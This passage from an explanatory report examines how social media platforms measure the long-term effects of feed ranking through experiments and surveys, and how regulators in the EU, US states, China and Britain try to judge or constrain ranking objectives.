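| 3 months | +0.11% |
| 6 months | −0.10% |
| 1 year | −0.35% |
| 2 years | −0.54% |

The effect turns negative after about four and a half months. Adding users to the two-week test would make the estimate of the +0.34% more precise but would not reveal the later reversal.

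Microsoft deliberately gave some users of its search engine, Bing, worse results. At first, these users put more effort into refining their searches to complete the same task, which many platforms would count as engagement. But they gradually lost confidence in Bing and came back less often.

Long experiments can mislead too if analysts look only at the people who remain. Suppose 1,000 users start on each version. After a year, 950 remain on the old version and use it for 60 minutes a day, while 900 remain on the new one and use it for 62. Daily use per remaining user is 3% higher on the new version, but daily use per original user is 2% lower, at 55.8 minutes rather than 57. Simionato, Wang and Tonon (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects*, similarly warn that a change can look good early and neutral later, yet bring less total value because it drove people away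 in the meantime.

### What happened at YouTube and Facebook

YouTube's switch from clicks to watch time in 2012 is probably the best-known case of a platform accepting a short-term loss. YouTube changed its suggested videos in March and its search results a few months later. Cristos Goodrow, who spent over a decade building the recommender, recalls in a later post for YouTube that views immediately dropped by 20%. But YouTube announced at the time, in *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, that watch time rose immediately. Views and watch time moved in opposite directions from the start and neither changed direction, so YouTube had to decide which mattered more.

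The long-term effect is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues cite Goodrow's post for a long-term increase in retention, but the post gives no retention figures. YouTube told Business Insider that watch time kept growing by 50% a year, but without a holdout group nobody can tell how much of that came from the new objective.

Watch time also had problems. Goodrow admits that he sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have used YouTube to learn a language or improve his cooking. YouTube therefore began to measure "valued watchtime", which includes only videos that viewers rate four or five stars out of five. It would not tell Fortune (2019) whether it had abandoned watch time as a goal.

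YouTube's treatment of tabloid-style videos is a better example of a reversal. YouTube noticed in 2015 that such videos were appearing on people's homepages and started to demote them. In a 2017 book by the investor John Doerr, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, Goodrow says that watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered after three months and was higher than in a holdout group. In the later post for YouTube, Goodrow reports that watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months and doesn't mention an initial drop. The accounts both end with a gain and could both be accurate, but only the book contains evidence of a reversal.

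The reversal at Facebook mentioned earlier took longer. The company gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms, the parts of the ranking score that push down content such as clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. The first result comes from a leaked internal document and the second from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. Cunningham and colleagues don't say how much less active these users were.

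In *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, an interview with Hendrix (2024), Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for four and a half years, says it is hard to convince people that something bad for their current metrics will be good in two years. That is a long wait for a team whose managers review its results every few months.

Facebook also saw an effect reverse when it stopped sending irrelevant notifications. Time spent fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group.

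These cases all involve content quality, where reversals are more likely. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) offers an explanation. People can judge a joke or a picture on the spot, so their immediate reaction is a good guide to its quality. They can't judge a factual claim that way, so ranking by reactions favours the most intriguing claims, whether or not they are true. If this is right, short tests should be more reliable for entertainment than for informative content.

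Improving content may not increase retention, even eventually. Cunningham reports that demoting offensive or hyper-partisan content often reduces it. Some evidence also supports the workshop participants' view that reversals are rare overall. Microsoft looked for experiments in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction and found none. In the Netflix comparison described earlier, results after two weeks and two months usually led to the same decision.

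But two months would not have been enough to detect the reversal in the invented example, where the effect is still positive after four months. The changes that platforms follow for longer are not a fair sample either, because teams usually stop an experiment early when its effects are very large, whether good or bad. Few public studies have followed changes for a year or more, so the claim that reversals are rare is based mostly on the impressions of people who work with such tests.

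The size of an effect changes more often than its direction. Badges that alert Pinterest users to something new raised the number of daily users by 7% at first, but the gain had fallen to 2.5% more than a year later. At the music service Pandora, by contrast, the effects of changing the amount of advertising could more than double between the second month and the end of the first year.

### Replacing engagement ranking with a chronological feed

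Long experiments also provide the best evidence in favour of engagement. Several platforms have kept some users on feeds that mostly show the newest posts first, and Cunningham and colleagues collected the public results.

| Platform | When measured | Change compared with the usual feed |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | After 10 days | 3% less time, still falling |
| Facebook, 2020 | Average over 3 months | 20% less time |
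| Instagram, 2020 | Average over 3 months | 10% less time |
| Twitter, group started in 2016 | Reported in 2022 | About 38% fewer posts seen per day |

The two Facebook results suggest that a ten-day test can greatly underestimate the loss, although the experiments ran in different years and may have used somewhat different feeds.

None of these figures measures retention directly. The published results of the Facebook and Instagram experiments don't include the number of daily users. Cunningham, who has worked as a data scientist at large platforms, estimates that engagement ranking typically increases daily users by 1% to 9% and time spent by 10% to 99%. Several platforms at the 2024 workshop confirmed that chronological feeds reduced retention for months or years.

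These experiments compare a platform's entire ranking system with something close to no ranking. The usual feed also uses quality terms and rules for variety, so predicted engagement may not explain the whole difference in results. An operator who wants to promote informative content would normally keep predicted engagement in the ranking score and add something to it, which none of these experiments tested.

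Chronological feeds did not clearly inform people better either. In the 2020 experiments, they increased the share of political news in what people saw on Facebook by 40%, but they also increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources, by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram.

### Why effects on well-being are so hard to detect

The survey of 100,000 people described earlier found no difference in well-being between users with Facebook's 2018 "meaningful social interactions" ranking and a holdout group. Interpreting this result requires knowing the smallest effect the survey could have detected.

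The calculation behind the survey sizes given earlier measures effects in standard deviations, the usual unit for how much people differ from one another. If each of two groups contains $n$ people, the difference between their averages has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/n}$. For an 80% chance of finding a real effect $d$ at the usual 5% significance level, the effect has to be 2.8 times the standard error. This gives

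$$n = \frac{2 \times 2.8^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

| Effect, in standard deviations | Answers needed per group | People to ask per group if 2% answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,400 | 320,000 |
| 0.02 | 40,000 | 2 million |
| 0.01 | 160,000 | 8 million |

Detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many people. If Facebook's 100,000 answers were divided equally between the two groups, the survey could reliably detect effects as small as about 0.018. If only 10,000 came from the holdout group, the smallest effect it could reliably detect was about 0.03. The change therefore probably had no large average effect on the people who received it, although a smaller one could have gone unnoticed.

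Platforms can measure behaviour much more precisely because they record it for everyone. Pinterest's two-month experiment with revisited images, reported in *Save, Revisit, Retain*, had about 12 million users in each group. By the same formula, that is enough to detect a change in average behaviour of about 0.001 standard deviations. A platform can therefore detect a tiny loss of engagement without knowing whether it came with a larger gain in knowledge. If launch decisions depend on statistically significant results, they will tend to favour engagement regardless of its importance.

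The limit of about 0.05 standard deviations that Cunningham and colleagues reported for effects on broad outcomes is plausible. Health, work and family affect people's well-being far more than the order of their feed does, and most ranking changes replace only some of the posts. In the French experiment described earlier, asking people to stay off Facebook altogether changed their well-being by about 0.05 standard deviations, so reordering the feed is unlikely to have a much larger effect.

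Effects on specific experiences are easier to find than effects on overall well-being. When Instagram hid the number of likes, 2% fewer people reported comparing themselves unfavourably with others, but the change had no measurable effect on well-being. An operator who promotes explainers about pensions should likewise test whether people know more about pensions, since the effect on their general knowledge will be much smaller.

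A null result is most useful when reported with a confidence interval. Suppose 6,400 people in each group take a knowledge test, and the group with the new ranking scores 0.01 standard deviations higher. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about −0.025 to 0.045. The result makes a gain of 0.1 very unlikely, but it can't distinguish a gain of 0.03 from no gain. Whether a gain of 0.03 would be worth having depends on the drawbacks of the new ranking, which are small if users barely notice the additional explainers.

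### Effects that reach people outside the test

Even a two-year experiment that randomly assigns millions of individual users misses some effects. Someone who learns from an explainer that the polling station has moved may tell a neighbour who is in the control group. Both groups also watch videos by the same creators, so the comparison misses how creators respond to the change. If enough voters become better informed, candidates may campaign differently, which affects everyone in the country.

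Let $d$ be the direct effect of having the new ranking oneself, and $s$ the indirect effect of everyone having it. If a share $p$ of users has it and the indirect effect grows in proportion, then the outcomes are

$$\text{new ranking: } d + ps, \qquad \text{old ranking: } ps$$

The difference is $d$, so the indirect effect cancels out. Suppose the direct effect on knowledge is 0.02 standard deviations, and creators would respond to a full launch with better explainers that add 0.05. The experiment would measure 0.02, but the launch would raise knowledge by 0.07. If creators instead responded with poor imitations that lowered knowledge by 0.03, the experiment would still measure 0.02, but the launch would lower knowledge by 0.01 overall.

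This limits what one can conclude from Facebook's null result on well-being. Iyer recalls in the interview with Hendrix that many publishers told Meta its incentives led them to publish things they weren't proud of. Holdout users saw material from the same publishers, so comparing them with other users would miss any harm that the publishers' response did to both groups.

The results for chronological feeds have the same limitation. A user who spends less time on Facebook also writes fewer comments, which makes Facebook less attractive to their friends. Cunningham therefore expects that switching everyone to a chronological feed would reduce use by more than the experiments suggest.

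To measure indirect effects, a platform can randomize whole groups. It could give the new ranking to 10% of users in some towns and 90% in others. Comparing people who still have the old ranking in the two kinds of town would show how much they are affected by what others see. This works for effects that spread through conversations between neighbours, but not for effects on national politics or on creators whose audience is spread across the country.

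Randomizing groups also makes an experiment much less precise, because people in the same town resemble each other and share the same local events. With $m$ people per town and a correlation of ρ between them, the sample is worth only as much as one that is smaller by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Suppose 160,000 people take the knowledge test, 4,000 in each of 40 towns. With a correlation of 0.01, the factor is 41, so the experiment is about as informative as one with 3,900 individuals and can reliably detect only effects of about 0.09 or larger. If the same 160,000 people were spread across 400 towns, that limit would fall to about 0.03. Adding more towns is therefore more useful than adding more people in each town.

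Researchers can also create separate versions of a feed, each with its own users and counting only their clicks. An article that gets early clicks by chance in one version rises there without affecting the others, so researchers can see how much a publisher's success depends on quality and how much on luck. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists register their experiments in advance, lists a "parallel-world" experiment of this kind on the Graze Trending News feed, with an end date of March 2027. The experiment should also show whether a different ranking would spread attention beyond the established publishers.

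### The sleep reminders that kept people up

The recommender can also carry effects from one period to another, because it learns from what users do during an experiment. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* gives an example from a field experiment. In the spring of 2022, a Chinese short-video platform had 28 celebrities record short clips telling viewers to go to bed. For a randomly chosen 10% of users, the platform raised the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until the user had received one.

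The researchers compared 100,000 users from each group. About 18% of the treatment group received a reminder during the campaign, compared with 2% of the control group. The treatment group used the app 14.8% more at night and 2.2% more overall, rather than going to bed earlier. After the campaign, total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks, and night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

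The researchers' explanation is that the platform had been showing some users less celebrity content than they wanted. The clips prompted these users to respond, and the recommender learned from the responses and adjusted their feeds. Over the next eight weeks, the share of recommendations was 3.9% larger for games and 2.5% larger for anime, but 2.4% smaller for books and 1.3% smaller for current affairs. These are relative changes in small shares. Books, for example, fell from 1.26% of recommendations to about 1.23%. Because people used the app more, they still received slightly more videos about current affairs than before.

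The effect is surprisingly large. If the reminders caused all of it, people who saw one because of the campaign nearly doubled their use at night. The researchers can't rule out that the celebrities simply made people fonder of the app. But people did not watch more live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't select, and the categories that gained most were those that fans of celebrity content already tended to watch. Both findings support the learning explanation. If the recommender also applied what it learned to users in the control group, the true effect was larger than the estimate.

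The experiment gives operators a reason not to judge a well-intentioned campaign by how many people saw it. It also suggests an easy way to promote informative content. A platform that rarely shows someone science videos gets little evidence of whether they would enjoy them, so showing more of them for a week could have a lasting effect on the feeds of people who turn out to like them. The experiment didn't test this approach, which would do nothing for people who skip the videos.

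### Experiments without the platform's cooperation

Outside researchers used to depend on platforms to run such tests. They can now change a feed themselves with a browser extension that reorders the posts after the platform sends them. In a 2025 experiment on X, Piccardi and co-authors used one to move posts expressing hostility between parties lower in the feed. After ten days, participants felt about 2 points less hostile to the other side on a 100-point scale.

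In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) did this on a larger scale and for much longer. They invited researchers to propose new ranking algorithms. A panel of experts chose three, and the organizers added two of their own. Their extension changed participants' feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included the American presidential election. The analysis covers 9,386 people, of whom 2,729 kept the platforms' usual ranking.

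On average, the five algorithms reduced an index of hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt about their own party and the other narrowed by about 1.5 points out of 100. The effect is small, and with ten main outcomes, one could plausibly pass the 5% threshold by chance. But all five algorithms moved the index in the same direction, and the size of the effect is close to what Piccardi and co-authors found.

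The algorithm most relevant to informative content added news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum. The news was matched to each user's interests and made up as much as 15% of the feed. Hostility fell by 0.044 standard deviations, one of the two largest reductions. However, users rated their experiences on the platforms 0.068 standard deviations lower, and they did not do measurably better on questions about the news.

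The news may have taught people something that the experiment could not detect. The group that received it had 1,444 members, and a simple comparison with the control group could reliably detect only effects of about 0.09 standard deviations or larger. Adjusting for each person's earlier answers made the comparison more sensitive, but only 3,739 people across all groups completed the last survey. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, while people do most of their scrolling on phones. Even so, if additional news were a powerful way to inform people, six months of it should have produced a visible gain. Together with the small gains in the two-week experiment in France and Germany, the result suggests that adding news to a feed teaches the average adult little.

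The new algorithms reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X. These figures exclude phone use and any response by creators. Stray and colleagues conclude that one cannot assume every platform has already found the best trade-off between its own interests and society's. X, at least, seems to have had room to improve on both.

Researchers have more control on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders run their own feeds. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* describes a field experiment there with an algorithm that diversified how extreme the posts in a feed were. Participants became more accurate about what other people consider acceptable, and they enjoyed the platform no less. An open network would also let researchers give a whole community the same feed and study how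 its creators respond, which they cannot do with a browser extension on individual computers.

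## Judging a platform's objective from outside

A browser extension lets researchers test another ranking, but it doesn't show them which objective a platform has chosen for its own ranking. Regulators, courts and auditors can demand that information from the company, or infer some of it from how the feed behaves.

### What outsiders can ask for

The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, asked 16 experts, including Stray, Sigerson and Iyer, what platforms should have to disclose. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) sets out the group's proposals, and the institute's *Better Feeds Model Bill* (2025) turns them into a draft law for American states.

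| Request | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Terms and weights in the ranking score | Which predicted reactions count most | Doesn't show what users gain |
| Metrics for judging product teams | What the company rewards its staff for | The company could publish one set and use another |
| Results of year-long holdouts | The combined effect of a year's changes | The company runs the experiment and chooses the measurements |
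| Outside surveys of regret | Whether users wish they had used the service less | Can't separate the ranking from the rest of the service |
| Tests of the feed itself | How the feed responds to particular behaviour | Test accounts may not behave like real people |

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of their recommenders. Moehring and colleagues found that these disclosures list the inputs to a ranking but mostly omit how much weight each one gets. Only TikTok and Snap gave any information about weights, and both weighted engagement most heavily. No platform disclosed how it judged whether a recommender was successful. X later disclosed much more by releasing its weights, but they don't show which results X relies on when deciding whether to launch a change.

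The metrics used to judge staff may be the most revealing item in the table. Suppose a platform includes predicted "worth your time" answers in its ranking score but pays engineers bonuses for increasing viewing time. The engineers then have a reason to try smaller and smaller weights on the survey answers, and each reduction that lengthens viewing will look like a success. Companies often tie staff incentives to engagement, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*.

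To protect trade secrets, the model bill would let platforms sort their weights into four groups by importance instead of publishing the numbers. A regulator would need each term's share of the total to find out whether engagement dominates, and the groups don't show it. Suppose a score has twelve terms, three in each group. Predicted survey answers and watch time each have an importance of 10, replies have 9, and nine other kinds of engagement have 5 each. The survey term belongs to the top group but contributes only 10 out of 74, or 14% of the total.

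### Can anyone check long-term user value?

The model bill would require every feed that uses personal data to maximize one or more measures of "long-term user value" by default. It defines this as outcomes that match the "deliberative, forward-looking preferences or aspirations" that users have expressed through settings, surveys and similar information. Predictions of survey answers also count, but engagement does not.

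An auditor can check whether a platform uses the right kind of data, and a platform that maximizes watch time fails this check. But the platform chooses its own metrics, and some would pass without showing much benefit to users. For example, Meta's question about how likely people were to return is forward-looking, so predicted answers to it would arguably qualify, even though wanting to return is not a lasting benefit.

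The boundary between engagement and stated preferences is also unclear. The bill defines engagement as any interaction with an item, including signs of approval or disapproval, and treats accounts as items. Read literally, the definition could rule out using "not interested" buttons or follows. Yet the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) accepts follows as a sign of long-term preferences when nothing more explicit is available.

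A platform could sincerely maximize predicted survey answers even if those predictions barely match users' real answers. An auditor who inspected only the code would find nothing wrong, so auditors also have to survey users.

Moehring and colleagues propose that outsiders survey users about regret. They cite a 2024 Harris Poll in which almost half of Generation Z users reportedly regretted the invention of TikTok, X and Snapchat, while far fewer regretted YouTube or Netflix. Such surveys don't need the platform's cooperation, and regulators in Britain and Australia already survey people regularly about their experiences online. But someone may regret TikTok's invention because of its effect on their friends, and their answer doesn't show whether a different ranking would help. Regret is also a poor guide to missed opportunities, because a person who never saw a good explanation of pensions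 doesn't know what they missed.

A better test would be to ask a random sample of users in January what they want from the platform and check in December whether they got it. Someone who wanted to learn Spanish could take a short Spanish test. The bill's definition seems to allow this, because any answer to a platform's questions counts as survey data.

Platforms might still choose something less ambitious because the penalties would be high. Users could sue for at least $5,000 per violation, so a mistake that affected a million users could cost $5 billion. A company would probably prefer a simple survey question that is easy to defend in court.

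The bill would also require platforms to withhold recommender changes from some users for at least 12 months, publish the results, and pay for a yearly independent audit. Moehring and colleagues want an auditor to examine both the old and new versions because a platform could make the new one look better by neglecting the old one, for instance by not retraining its models.

Even an honestly run holdout would not show whether the platform has the right objective. If the platform ranked by engagement last year and still does, both groups see feeds ranked by engagement, and the comparison shows only whether this year's version is better than last year's. To test the objective, the platform would have to give some users a feed ranked by a different objective.

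Withholding changes can also do harm. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) describes a TikTok control group of about 10% of users who did not receive changes intended to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. An internal review found that the group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Moehring and colleagues would let platforms give such protections to everyone at once. The model bill leaves this exemption to a state attorney general's discretion, which is too weak a safeguard.

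The institute acknowledges that courts might strike down laws like this one. A 2026 Alabama bill that borrowed its ideas on disclosure and user control is listed as dead in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2026).

### The European case against TikTok

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's For You feed breaks the law. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the feed recommends more of a type of content the more a user interacts with it, even if it is about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission considers such "rabbit holes" a danger to mental health, especially for minors and vulnerable adults. It criticizes both TikTok's assessment of the risk and its attempts to reduce it.

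Martin reports that officials told journalists EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. The regulators deliberately examined videos that were legal and allowed by TikTok's rules. One video about what someone eats in a day may be harmless, but officials argued that hundreds in a row can do damage.

The case shows that outsiders can learn a lot about a platform without knowing its exact algorithm, which one official said the investigators had not needed. They obtained internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They concluded that TikTok's techniques for varying the feed don't work, that refreshing it helps only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that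 platforms can't game them, but this also makes it hard for other researchers to check the results.

TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). The company can now examine and challenge the evidence. If the Commission confirms the breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its annual global revenue.

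The Commission wants TikTok to base its recommendations on what users explicitly ask for instead of how long they watch. That would probably help people who are trying to leave a rabbit hole, but someone with an eating disorder may ask for dieting videos. A rule that simply required variety could make a feed worse for learning, since a person learning Spanish benefits from a long series of Spanish lessons.

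In September 2026 the Commission also proposed a KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement when they recommend content to children. The platform in the twelve-term example could comply even though engagement contributes 86% of its score, because the score also includes other terms.

The DSA requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't use profiling. A Dutch court ordered Meta to make this option easy to reach and to stop switching users back to the profiled feed, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?*. But platforms usually meet the requirement with a chronological or non-personalized feed, which removes engagement ranking but doesn't make the content more informative.

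### American laws and free speech

California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976) bars platforms from showing minors feeds based on their past behaviour unless a parent consents. It also limits a minor's default feed to one hour a day and requires platforms to assess by 2027 whether a user is a minor (Stanciuc, 2026, *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech*). Google, which owns YouTube, asked a federal court to block key parts of the law, as did Meta and TikTok, but Judge Edward Davila refused on 5 August 2026.

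The companies argued that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects arranging a feed as a form of speech. They relied on a 2024 Supreme Court ruling about content moderation. Davila agreed that moderation can be expressive, because a platform that bans self-harm content is making a value judgment. But he described a personalized feed as "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". A platform recommends cat videos because it predicts that the user will watch them, not to express its management's views.

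If a platform promotes explanations of vaccines because it thinks people should understand them, it is making a judgment that Davila would consider expressive. A state that ordered platforms to promote such explanations would therefore probably face a stronger free-speech objection than California does for restricting ranking by engagement.

Later that month, Davila refused to pause the law a second time, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. The companies then turned to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. In October, California urged that court to uphold the restrictions, according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026).

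The Minnesota Legislature's *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025) instead requires platforms to disclose how they assess the quality of content and users' expressed preferences, and how they use these assessments. It defines expressed preferences as "freely given, considered, specific, and unambiguous", and excludes time spent, comments and reshares. A platform could meet the disclosure requirement by disclosing that it ignores these preferences, so Tech and Social Cohesion overstates the law when it describes it as requiring platforms to provide controls and limit ranking that ignores users' wishes.

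Minnesota also requires platforms to describe every product experiment on 1,000 or more users, including its effects on how much those users view content that they consider low in quality or that goes against their preferences. These descriptions could be very useful evidence, but there could be too many to read, since a platform that runs 10,000 experiments a year would have to describe up to 27 a day. Moehring and colleagues prefer to concentrate on the few metrics a company uses to judge its teams.

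The law took effect on 1 July 2025, while a challenge by NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, was pending in federal court. Only the attorney general can enforce it. The legislature extended it in 2026, and from July 2027 platforms will also have to explain how they estimate users' ages. A separate new law requires parental consent for accounts of children under 16 and bans infinite scrolling and push notifications on those accounts, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives.

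NetChoice argues that the disclosure law forces companies to express views and reveal trade secrets, and gives the state an indirect way to influence what they publish. EPIC, a privacy organization that supports SB 976 in court, replies that companies have no evidence for equating opaque algorithms with a newspaper's editorial judgment. It also disputes the claim that every disclosure forces companies to take positions on controversial topics.

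EPIC's response is convincing for weights, because a company can publish how much a reply counts without taking a position on anything. Explaining how it judges quality comes closer to expressing an opinion. The Ninth Circuit has found that another California law probably violated the First Amendment by requiring platforms to disclose their policies on subjects such as hate speech and misinformation. NetChoice is also right that disclosure creates pressure, and Moehring and colleagues say they hope it will change what platforms optimize. But pressure from users and journalists who read the disclosures is much less intrusive than a government order about which posts to promote.

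### Promoting informative content by rule

China combines limits on use with control over what children see. In September 2021 Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, moved users under 14 who had registered with their real names into a youth mode. The mode limits them to 40 minutes a day, blocks use at night, and offers videos that include science experiments, museum exhibitions and explanations of history. California's law withholds personalized feeds from children but does not require educational content in their place.

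China also requires platforms to let all users switch off personalized recommendations, and it prohibits addictive algorithms. In *Who Is Accountable for Society's Addiction to Scrolling?* (2026), published in the state magazine Beijing Review, commentators complain that the products don't match these rules. Users of Hongguo, a short-drama app from Douyin's owner, spend an average of 150 minutes a day on it. One commentator asks why platforms can't turn on teen mode as soon as they identify a young user, without waiting for parents to set it up. Hongguo has stopped rewarding viewers with credits and introduced rest reminders, but the experiment with celebrity sleep reminders showed that such messages can increase use.

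A youth mode might teach children something, since the evidence for lasting benefits is strongest for young children watching programmes made to teach. But children who find it dull may borrow a parent's phone. Neither its time limit nor its number of science videos shows what children learn.

Britain relies on prominence, or making public-service content easy to find. The Media Act 2024 provides for public broadcasters' apps to be prominent on major smart-TV systems. In July 2025 Ofcom, the media regulator, recommended prominence for public-service content on video platforms, especially YouTube, and said there was a strong case for legislation.

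People may not watch a programme or learn from it just because it is easy to find. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, adding news to feeds produced no measurable gain in knowledge. Public broadcasters also make comedies, so a platform might satisfy a prominence rule by promoting sitcom clips.

The objection about state control is stronger here than for limits on compulsive use. Someone has to decide which content deserves promotion, and a government with the power to order more science videos could also use it to order more propaganda. The danger is obvious in China, where platforms must register their algorithms with regulators and the ruling party controls the news. Britain reduces it by favouring organizations instead of individual videos and by giving the job to a regulator independent of ministers. This makes it harder for a minister to promote or suppress a particular story. However,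 favouring organizations also gives established broadcasters an advantage over an independent teacher whose videos may explain the subject better.

### Benefits that the rules leave out

A platform could show only good comedy, stop after an hour, publish its weights and give its users exactly what they ask for. It would harm nobody, but its users would not learn anything about the local election from it.

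| Rule | Status | Main aim | Could the comedy platform comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, as applied to TikTok | In force, findings preliminary | Preventing harm | Yes |
| California's SB 976 | In force during the appeal | Limiting compulsive use by minors | Yes |
| Minnesota's disclosure law | In force, challenged in court | Informing the public about ranking | Yes |
| Knight-Georgetown model bill | Proposal | Serving users' own long-term preferences | Yes, if they want comedy |
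| Douyin's youth mode | Introduced in 2021 | Limiting use and educating children | No |
| British prominence on video platforms | Recommended in 2025 | Making public-service content easy to find | Possibly, with broadcasters' comedies |

The DSA covers some harms to society, such as the spread of disinformation, but the comedy platform spreads none. Moehring and colleagues include societal benefits among their aims and want holdouts to measure harms or benefits to individuals or society, as each platform defines them. The model bill requires only measures of value to individual users. If voters never ask for election explainers because the benefit to each of them is tiny, a platform can ignore the benefit to the town and still comply.

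Lawmakers have good reasons to start with harm. A court can examine what happened to a particular child more easily than it can establish that a recommender helped a town run slightly better. Preventing harm also doesn't usually require officials to decide what people should know.

Disclosure rules could cover some of the wider benefits of informative content without prescribing how platforms rank posts. For countries outside the United States, Moehring and colleagues propose that platforms continuously publish a representative sample of the public posts that people see in a typical session. Researchers could use it to estimate what share of a feed is explanatory and whether that share is growing. A regulator could also add a short quiz on subjects such as voting procedures to the yearly holdout survey. An independent body would write the questions, and platforms would have to publish the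 scores. The quiz would measure what users know, but not how much their knowledge benefits other people.
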